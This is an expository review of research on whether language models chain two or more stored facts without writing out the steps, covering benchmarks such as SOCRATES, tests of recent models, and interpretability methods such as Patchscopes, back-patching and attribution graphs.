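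*Dynamic Weight Grafting* transferred selected weights from a fine-tuned model to the pretrained one, and also found that fine-tuned models retrieve new facts in two places, at the tokens that name the entity and at the final token. Either place is sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needs both. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also supports the idea of double storage. It measured how many two-hop questions and answers transformers of different sizes could learn, and the results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer latently, but only once if it writes out the steps.

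Small standard transformers couldn't use a second fact that they had seen only on its own, but OLMo could often use a newly learned mayor. Mean rank is a lenient measure, since the right answer can score well without coming first. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, particularly when the new fact came second. At one learning rate, OLMo learned the single facts but answered two-hop questions much less well than at a rate about a third as high.

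### Why two new facts may still fail

If OLMo can use a new fact in either hop, it's less obvious why other models fail when both facts are new. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the bridge's format, similar to the one found in small looped networks, but they didn't test this by exchanging bridge vectors.

Their staged training doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the second facts were in the wrong layers. It placed them in layers 12–24 of a 32-layer model. In OLMo, which also has 32 layers, facts stored anywhere in the first 24 were of little use as second hops. The useful depth may differ between the two models, but a natural next step would be to repeat the staged training with the second facts in the last eight layers.

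The successful and failed experiments also used different kinds of bridge. Tokyo and the programming language Scala are familiar from pretraining, so the model already has an internal vector for each that works with many of its stored facts. In the failed experiments, the bridge was an invented spouse whom the model knew only from fine-tuning. It's therefore unclear whether chaining requires a familiar fact or only a familiar bridge. Combining the two datasets from Feng and colleagues would test this. A model could learn that one invented person lives in Tokyo and that another is Tokyo's mayor, then be asked to name the mayor of the first person's city.

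The results may also depend on model size and age. The fine-tuned models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models do much better on natural facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions. It is unclear whether newer models could chain two newly learned facts.

### How earlier training prepares the second lookup

Feng and colleagues also asked how pretraining makes new facts usable. Suppose a model has already learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorise the statement as a new fact, or learn to map its internal vector for Tokyo to "Japanese". The second is possible only if the model has already learned where the person lives, so the order of the training data should matter.

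To test this, they assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John wug the tiger. The training data never stated which animal belonged to which city. They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence about 80 people, in one of three orders, with every sentence shown eight times. They then trained it on only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and tested whether it could infer those people's animals.

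The model did well if it saw the "dax" facts first or both kinds of sentence mixed together. It did much worse if the "wug" sentences came first, although it learned all the training sentences regardless of order. It still improved a little with the "wug" sentences first, so some other mechanism must contribute. In the three other models, the order mattered less under some settings.

A second experiment located this learning in the weights. The researchers took the weights after training on the "dax" facts, $W_F$, and after further training on the "wug" sentences, $W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}}$. They added the difference to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people, $W_{F'}$:

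$$W_{\mathrm{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\mathrm{Impl}} - W_F)$$

If the weight change only stored each person's animal, the new model would give the old animals. If it stored a mapping from city to animal, the new model would give the animals of the new cities. The mean rank of the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the researchers added the weight change from a model that had trained on the "wug" sentences without knowing the cities, and the new animals' mean rank was 8.38. The old animals also ranked better than chance, with a mean rank of 3.30, so the model had partly memorised them too.

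The route from city to animal resembles the second lookup that small networks learn from two-hop questions. It also has the same limit, because the new people lived in the same 20 cities as the people in training. The experiment shows that OLMo could combine a new first fact with a second lookup it had practised, but not that it had learned to chain facts about cities it had not practised on.

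## What large models answer without writing out the steps

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, where no experimenter controls which facts appear together. To test whether a model can chain such facts, researchers ask it two-hop questions and require an immediate answer. In 2024, the best models rarely succeeded unless the bridge, the entity linking the two facts, was a country. By late 2025, one model correctly answered 60% of a different set of two-hop questions. Early tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, suggest that it can follow chains of four or five steps.

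### Each hop alone, then the chain

The test consists of three questions. In an example from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), the first two ask for the year Scarlett Johansson was born and the country that hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. The third combines them, and the model has to complete a sentence saying that in the year Johansson was born, "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". Johansson is the source, 1984 is the bridge and the United States is the end entity.

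Yang and colleagues call the success rate latent composability:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered correctly, with both facts known}}{\text{two-hop questions with both facts known}}$$

Without the condition that the model knows each single fact, a low score could just mean that it had never learned when Johansson was born. Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the failures that remain when a model knows both facts, as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* recounts.

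Chat models tend to write out their steps unless the prompt prevents it. Yang and colleagues therefore gave them a fill-in-the-blank task and told them not to reason. They discarded every case where a model wrote the bridge anyway, as in "1984, United States", or listed several possible answers.

A right answer doesn't show whether the model took one hop at a time or had stored the combined relation as a single mapping from people to host countries. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats this as an open question. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the model may have found the bridge and then failed to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites studies of internal vectors in which this often happened.

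### Two ways to score without the bridge

Johansson is American, and a list of events in the United States in 1984 might mention both her birth and the Los Angeles Olympics. A model trained on such text could link her name directly to the United States. It could also guess "the United States" because that phrase often follows "the country of". Either way, it would answer correctly without using the year 1984.

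Guessing is fairly easy to detect. Yang and colleagues asked each question again without the source, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name, and discarded the question if the model still answered correctly. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 two-hop questions and answers 20 of them correctly, including 10 that it also answers correctly without the source. Discarding those 10 lowers its score from 20% to 10 out of 90, or 11%. This check removes only right answers, some of which the model may have reached by chaining, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high.

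A remembered link between source and answer is harder to detect because it requires searching the training text. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus, for the sources and answers in Compositional Celebrities, an earlier dataset by Press and colleagues. For 85% of the questions, the source and answer appeared together at least once. For some types of question, such as those about the capital of a celebrity's country, they did so for every question. Models could therefore have used remembered links to answer, though this doesn't prove that any did.

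### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, from facts in Wikidata. They looked for pairs of well-known facts that texts rarely combine, and left out sources whose names reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington, which gave them about 100,000 test cases. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and kept only the 7,232 questions whose source and answer never appeared in the same document under any of their names.

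The search can't cover all training data, because most companies don't publish theirs. Yang and colleagues therefore also used Google Search to look for the same pairs across the web. The question types with high scores kept them after this stricter filter.

To measure how much the precautions mattered, they also made a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no filtering, and scored it without the check for guessing. Average composability was about three times as high.

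The filter may also have unintentionally made the questions harder. Famous people appear in documents alongside almost everything, so the people left after filtering are probably more obscure. Balesni and colleagues warn that shortcuts can produce spurious successes and that artificial test conditions can produce spurious failures.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both from 2024, did very well with one type of bridge and very badly with another:

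| Bridge | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is low because the bridge is a year in 96% of the questions. If the questions were split evenly between country and year bridges, GPT-4o would score about 45% with the same abilities. A single score for two-hop reasoning therefore depends as much on the dataset's mix of bridge types as on the model.

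The result for countries also comes from a narrow set of questions. About three quarters of them ask for a national anthem, most often that of the country where a certain university is located. The university's name may hint at the country, which would make the first hop easier, but the model would still have to get from the country to the anthem.

Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. Consistent with this, models that Karmim and colleagues pretrained on biographies of invented people could answer two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in combined statements.

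When GPT-4o could write out the steps, its composability was 92.8%, and the type of bridge made much less difference. Models almost never answered a question correctly without the steps but incorrectly with them. GPT-4o could use the year once it had written it down, so the low scores for years don't come from a general inability to combine the two facts.

Without written steps, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. On questions whose facts both models knew, GPT-4o was 6.7 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps. Yang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters alone wouldn't improve latent reasoning much.

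### Single facts come first in pretraining

Yang and colleagues tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, one for every thousand steps of its pretraining, to see when the ability appears. OLMo's developers have published its training data in the order it was used, so the researchers could confirm that the source and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence.

One of the questions is about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. The university and the Philippines repeatedly appeared together in OLMo's training data, as did the Philippines and its anthem, "Lupang Hinirang". OLMo learned to answer the two single-hop questions before it began to answer the two-hop question.

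Such cases were rare. Of the 110 two-hop questions for which OLMo gave both single facts correctly at some point and didn't seem to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. For 12 of them, it had learned the single facts first. We would expect this order if OLMo chained the facts, but models generally learn to answer easier questions first. Some of the 13 may also have been correct by chance, because OLMo had hundreds of chances to answer each question.

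The checkpoints don't show whether the ability arrives suddenly, as it does in small networks trained on two-hop prompts. Each answer counts as right or wrong, which can make gradual learning look like a jump. Tracking the probability of "Lupang Hinirang" across the checkpoints would be more informative. OLMo learned to answer only a few scattered questions, which doesn't look like the general solution that small networks find.

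### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4

In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models released up to late 2025. Most of his questions start with a numerical fact, such as someone's age at death or an element's atomic number. The model has to use this number to find something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus that number. Three-hop questions add another step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's birth year.

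In one two-hop question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The two facts are unrelated, so a text is unlikely to have connected Tesla with radon in this way. Greenblatt also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

The prompt contained example questions with immediate answers, and anything written before the answer counted as an error. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and gave it 20 examples to discourage reasoning. He also counted a response as wrong if it came with any reasoning. He estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

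He also tried adding filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three with whichever prompt worked best. No model noticeably beat chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better; Opus 4 outperformed the later Opus 4.5.

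These scores are percentages of all questions, including any where the model didn't know one of the facts. Including those questions makes little difference for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. For GPT-4, missing facts may explain some of the failures.

The dataset isn't comparable with SOCRATES question by question, but most of its chains have a number as the bridge, and GPT-4o struggled badly when the bridge was a year. Gemini's 60% is therefore good evidence of progress, though the exact figure depends on the choice of facts. On a subset that Greenblatt thought would be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

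Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Both methods give the model more positions that can draw on the whole question. In the Tesla question, for example, "atomic number" comes before Tesla's name, so the causal mask prevents the model from using the name when it processes those words. In a second copy of the question, the same words can draw on the name in the first copy. Neither method adds layers, so the longest sequence of dependent steps stays the same, but the extra positions may give the model more chances to find the bridge early enough. Whatever the reason, a wrong answer to the bare question doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

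### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

Greenblatt also asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number plus an age at death. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, as small transformers do when they compare two stored facts. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 36.0%.

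The harder version used a slightly different mix of facts, but that could hardly explain such a drop. Models are very good at naming elements from their atomic numbers. The problem seems to be that the model can't start the last lookup until it has computed the sum.

In another test, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt. For each hop, Opus 4.5 received a table of all the possible entries, such as the physicists who won the Nobel Prize each year. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question several times, the model answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Four hops had been too many for every model when it had to recall the facts from its weights. But a model can solve the task with tables by matching strings, much as the small network with two-hop prompts does, so success there is little evidence of how well it recalls facts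 from its weights.

### GPT-6 Astra

The newest results, from September 2026, are in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which includes 1,000 questions from a task called N-hop lookup. Astra answered all of them correctly without written steps, even with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. The task's name suggests that the links are in the prompt. If so, this result should be grouped with Greenblatt's tables.

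The only test on stored facts so far is informal. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never did worse than Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

Four of the prompts shorten the same chain by dropping steps from the start. The longest version goes from Einstein's birth city to the longest river there, then to the last national capital on that river, and then to the inventor the capital's airport is named after. The model then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number.

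| Starting point in the question | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it first had to find Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

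The test lacks some of the controls in SOCRATES. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that skipped the chain and guessed one of the seven corresponding elements would be right about 14% of the time. Astra was right in 4 of 20 runs (20%) on the longest version, hardly better than guessing, but it scored well above 14% on the shorter versions. Repeated runs also measure only how reliably a model answers one question, not how many such questions it can answer. But Subramani made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

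Astra's architecture may be one reason for the improvement. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra is a looped transformer. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, as it did in small networks.

Sebastian Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, notes that looping adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and argues that a larger model would have the same effect. The experiments with small networks give some reason to doubt this for stored facts, because looping helped even when the total number of layers stayed the same. But those networks had only a few layers and a few thousand facts, and Astra may differ from Sol in size and training data as well as in looping. Running Astra with fewer passes on the same questions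 would show how much the loops contribute, but only OpenAI can do that.

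## What is found inside large models as they answer

Researchers have also looked for the bridge inside large models, and they often find it. In a few closely studied cases, replacing the bridge changes the answer to match the new bridge. But large models also answer some two-hop questions with no detectable bridge, and in longer chains the answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the bridge.

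### Testing the two hops separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, from early 2024, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They tested each hop separately, whether or not the model answered correctly.

For the first hop, they tested whether describing the bridge makes the model recall it. They took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to measure the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "singer" to "plagiarist", and measured it again. If the description made no difference, the correct one would give the higher value half the time. When the song changed, the correct description gave the higher value in the best layer for 71% of prompts in the smallest model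 and 78% in the largest. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%.

For the second hop, they checked whether the model uses the bridge. Let $r(x)$ be the bridge's log-probability as read from the vector $x$. The researchers moved $x$ in the direction that raises $r$ fastest:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x r(x)$$

They then calculated whether a very small step would make the model's output more similar to its output for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". In the best layer, it did for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, in order of size. Chance is again 50%. Larger models were therefore better at the first hop but not at the second. The test also measures only the direction of the effect, so even when a prompt passes, the effect may be too small to change any answer.

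In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the tests were unrelated, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would lead both to succeed on about 45% of prompts. The comparison is rough because the best layers differ slightly, but it gives no sign that recalling the bridge on a prompt makes the model more likely to use it.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between types of question. In the largest model, the joint rate exceeded 64% for 12 of the 52 types. One of the most reliable types asks for the national anthem of a country that the prompt describes but doesn't name. It resembles the questions that later models answered well, in which the bridge entity was a country.

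### Where the bridge and the answer become readable

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues searched six models for both the bridge and the answer (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024). One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the source or without the first relation. They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

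Their main tool was Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe its own internal vectors. The experimenter copies a vector from the two-hop question into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, for example, the vector probably encodes him. Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers that the logit lens misses, because the copied vector passes through more layers before the model produces text.

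For correctly answered questions, the entities first became readable in these layers on average:

| Model | Layers in total | Bridge, at the end of the source | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
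| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

The bridge was readable at the end of the source in 46% to 75% of these questions, and the answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find the bridge, middle layers pass information about it to the last token, and later layers find the answer. To test the middle step, they stopped the last token from attending to the source in seven consecutive layers at a time. They also used two readings of the last token, and at least one of the three tests detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

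In three of the four Llama models in the table, the answer became readable at the last token earlier than the bridge did, which doesn't fit this account well. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't refute the account. Still, the last token may receive enough information about John Lennon to find his spouse but not to name him.

### Moving a late vector back to an earlier layer

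If the model finds the bridge too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact, as in small standard networks. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They ran the model on a question, recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, and ran the same question again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The vector then passes through some layers a second time, much as in a looped transformer. Back-patching changes no weights, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the bridge.

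Back-patching at the end of the source corrected from 32% of wrong answers in Llama 2 13B to 66% in Pythia 6.9B. At the last token, it corrected between 36% and 62%.

These figures count a wrong answer as repaired if back-patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some repairs could be luck. A control using the same number of vectors from unrelated questions would show how many were. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because they have no way to choose the right pair in advance.

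The direct evidence that the bridge becomes readable too late is mixed. In four of the six models, it became readable an average of 0.2 to 3 layers later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. In the other two, it was slightly earlier. The right answer was also readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of the wrong cases, so the models may sometimes have computed it but still given another.

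Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, offer an explanation that fits such cases. They traced how parts of the network contribute to the output logits and divided the recall of a single fact into four stages, two for the entity and two for the relation. Two-hop questions often fail in the last stage, when the model extracts the answer from the relation's position and conflicting logits interfere. According to Pan and colleagues, upper-layer features at the first relation can favour the bridge entity ("John Lennon" in the example) so strongly that it outweighs the end entity ("Yoko Ono").

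A proposed remedy, back attention, lets lower layers use vectors from higher layers. With it, a one-layer transformer matched the accuracy of a two-layer one, and four pretrained models improved across five datasets.

This improvement doesn't show whether the bridge entity was found too late for the second lookup or outweighed the answer in the output, because more processing could help in either case. A more informative experiment would weaken only the bridge entity's contribution to the output on questions the model gets wrong. The right answer should then appear if the model had already found it, but not if the second lookup never happened.

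### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single two-hop answer in much more detail. They gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model answered "Austin", and the bridge between Dallas and Austin is Texas.

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they added error terms to cover the difference between the substitute and the original, and kept the original model's attention patterns fixed. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected other features and the output,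 removed the weak links, and manually grouped features with similar meanings. They call the result an attribution graph.

In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The researchers conclude that the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

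The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the bridge, Texas, with California. They found the California features in a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The answer matched the inserted bridge, as it did when Ye and colleagues patched small networks, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the change. Similar swaps worked with bridges that aren't US states, but some needed stronger activation.

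The swap shows that the model can use the state to find the capital, but not how much the state normally contributes to the answer "Austin". The experiments suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, a much stronger change than removing them. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the direct link to Austin was probably still active, but the California features outweighed it. An experimenter could compare the two routes by blocking only the effect of Dallas on Texas and measuring how much the probability of "Austin" falls.

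The graph also doesn't explain why the model moves information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, because the attention patterns are held fixed. The example was chosen from among the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Answers without a readable bridge

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for composed and direct routes across 18 tasks. Each prompt gave ten input-output pairs and a new input. In one task, the input was a film and the output was its director's year of birth. In another, the input was an English word and the output was the Spanish translation of its opposite. The prompts didn't name either relation, to avoid pushing the model towards chaining.

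The researchers' main model, Llama 3 3B, failed the combined task on 20% to 100% of the examples, depending on the task, even though it could do each step separately. They then studied 12 tasks with enough correct answers. In the antonym task, the logit lens clearly showed the English antonym before the Spanish answer. In the film task, the model answered correctly, but the lens didn't show the director before the year of birth.

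In 82% of examples, the bridge was either nearly absent from the lens readings or close to the top. Accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks with a readable bridge, and the bridge was often readable even when the answer was wrong.

The researchers then looked for a reason why the tasks differ. For each task, they fitted a single vector $t$ that should lead from any source's embedding $e_A$ to the output vector $u_C$ of its answer:

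$$u_C \approx e_A + t$$

The better a simple shift fitted the combined relation, the less readable the bridge was ($r^2 = 0.65$). The correlation was about as strong in other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model answers directly when such a shift already represents the combined relation.

This is plausible, but a good fit may partly reflect how similar a task's answers are. The researchers compared only the first token of each answer, and birth years often begin with the same digits. A vector that points towards typical years could then fit fairly well without distinguishing one film from another.

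"Direct" here also means only that the lens detected no bridge, which could still be present in a form the lens can't detect, as in the small network trained without in-distribution atomic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick also took vectors in which the bridge was readable and inserted them into runs with different inputs. For instance, they moved a vector from the task of translating an antonym into German to the task of translating one into Spanish. On their measure, the original answer fell by 0.95 and the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym rose by 0.20. The German translation rose by 0.24, so the vector carried information about the German task as well as the antonym.

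Inserting a bridge had clearly less effect in runs that showed no readable bridge, which supports the idea of a direct route. But the researchers always inserted the vector at about the same place, in layer 18, so a run that used the bridge elsewhere or in another form could also have responded weakly.

### Does the readable order show the order of computation?

Most of these studies look for the bridge before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the order often reverses in longer chains. The researchers used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops and compared the first bridge at the end of the source with the answer at the last token. These are the results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

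| Hops | First bridge readable, mean layer | Answer readable, mean layer | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions for which both entities were readable, between 116 and 258 for each length. The order of the averages reverses only at four hops. In the other model, GPT-J 6B, it didn't reverse even at four hops, where the first bridge became readable at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5.

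The paper proposes that early layers recall many facts that the prompt's wording makes likely, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them. On this account, the model doesn't work strictly hop by hop.

The readings alone can't establish this, because an answer can be readable before the model has worked it out. If a question ends by asking for a continent or an official language, an early layer could favour a common answer of that type without using the source. Patchscopes can produce common countries and cities by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis with strict filters. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer still came first, but its average lead shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

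Patchscopes may also produce the result it is supposed to detect. A vector that contains John Lennon and the relation "spouse" goes through more layers in the second prompt, and these layers might retrieve Yoko Ono even if the original run hadn't yet done so. A bridge can also become readable too late, because the model may already be using it in a form that Patchscopes can't decode. The first layer where an entity is readable is therefore an unreliable guide to when the model computes it.

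The researchers also tested which vectors affect the answer by adding noise to the source's embedding, taking a vector from that run and inserting it into a run without noise. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer vectors at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the source. In Llama 3, replacing early-layer vectors at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing vectors at the source.

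In the model with the clearest inversion, the early signs of the answer seem to contribute little to the result. This would make sense if they were guesses from the wording, which would hardly change with the source. The inversion is therefore weak evidence against hop-by-hop computation in Llama 3, and by the same reasoning, the usual order in Biran and colleagues' table is only weak evidence for it. The Sacramento result is stronger evidence for it, because it depends on what happens when the bridge changes, not on when a lens first detects the bridge.

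### Intermediate steps in a newer Claude model

Most of the models above date from 2024 or earlier. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate steps in a more recent Claude model. They argue that a small set of internal representations carries the steps of silent reasoning and makes them available to many later computations. They compare this set to the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes information available for conscious report and deliberate thought.

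The researchers developed the Jacobian lens to find these representations. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures the average causal effect of an internal activation on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts, which picks out concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the resulting set the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe it as lying in a band of intermediate layers.

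Anthropic reports causal evidence that patterns in the J-space affect performance, although they are smaller than other representations. Once France is active there, for example, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Small networks often lack this kind of reusable intermediate representation.

When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". This fits the idea that recalling single facts and chaining them together depend on partly different mechanisms. But blocking the whole J-space can show only that a task needs something in it, not that the task needs a particular bridge. The experiment also doesn't measure how many two-hop questions Claude answers using a bridge. Because the lens detects concepts that the model could put into words,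 it may miss bridges that later layers use in another form.

### Large and small models compared

The small and large models are most alike in where the bridge appears. With stored facts, it tends to appear at the first token with access to both the source and the first relation. In the symbolic question "Barack, wife, born in", that token is "wife". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it is the last token of "Imagine". In the small network with facts in the prompt, the query itself instead retrieves the bridge from another position.

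The symbolic question puts the second relation last, but in the English question "spouse" comes before "Imagine", so a large model could find both John Lennon and Yoko Ono at the end of the source. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that all the entities in a chain, including the answer, were often readable there. Biran and colleagues looked for the answer only at the last token of the prompt, so their results can't show how often the model had already found it at the source.

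It is less clear which components recall the answer. Guo and colleagues' in-context network needed only attention. In Biran and colleagues' six models, which drew on stored facts, MLPs favoured the predicted token more often than attention did on correctly answered questions. In Llama 2 13B, an MLP did so in 69% of correct cases and an attention layer in 29%. *Layer-Order Inversion* attributes a larger part in selecting the answer to deep attention layers. Lindsey and colleagues' graph can't resolve this, because it breaks only the MLPs into features and treats the attention patterns as fixed. None of these studies traces a pair of attention lookups like the one in the small in-context network.

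The number of routes may differ mainly because the training data differ. The in-context network had no fixed link from A to C to memorise, whereas Wang and colleagues' stored-fact network memorised such links before it learned to chain facts. A language model can learn both single facts and many combined ones from its training text, and the Dallas example suggests that it can use both for the same answer.

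This matters for model editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model. Yang and colleagues pointed out in their early 2024 study that editing single facts isn't enough if the model recalls the combined fact instead of inferring it. If an editor changed only the state that Claude associates with Dallas, the direct link from Dallas could still favour "Austin".
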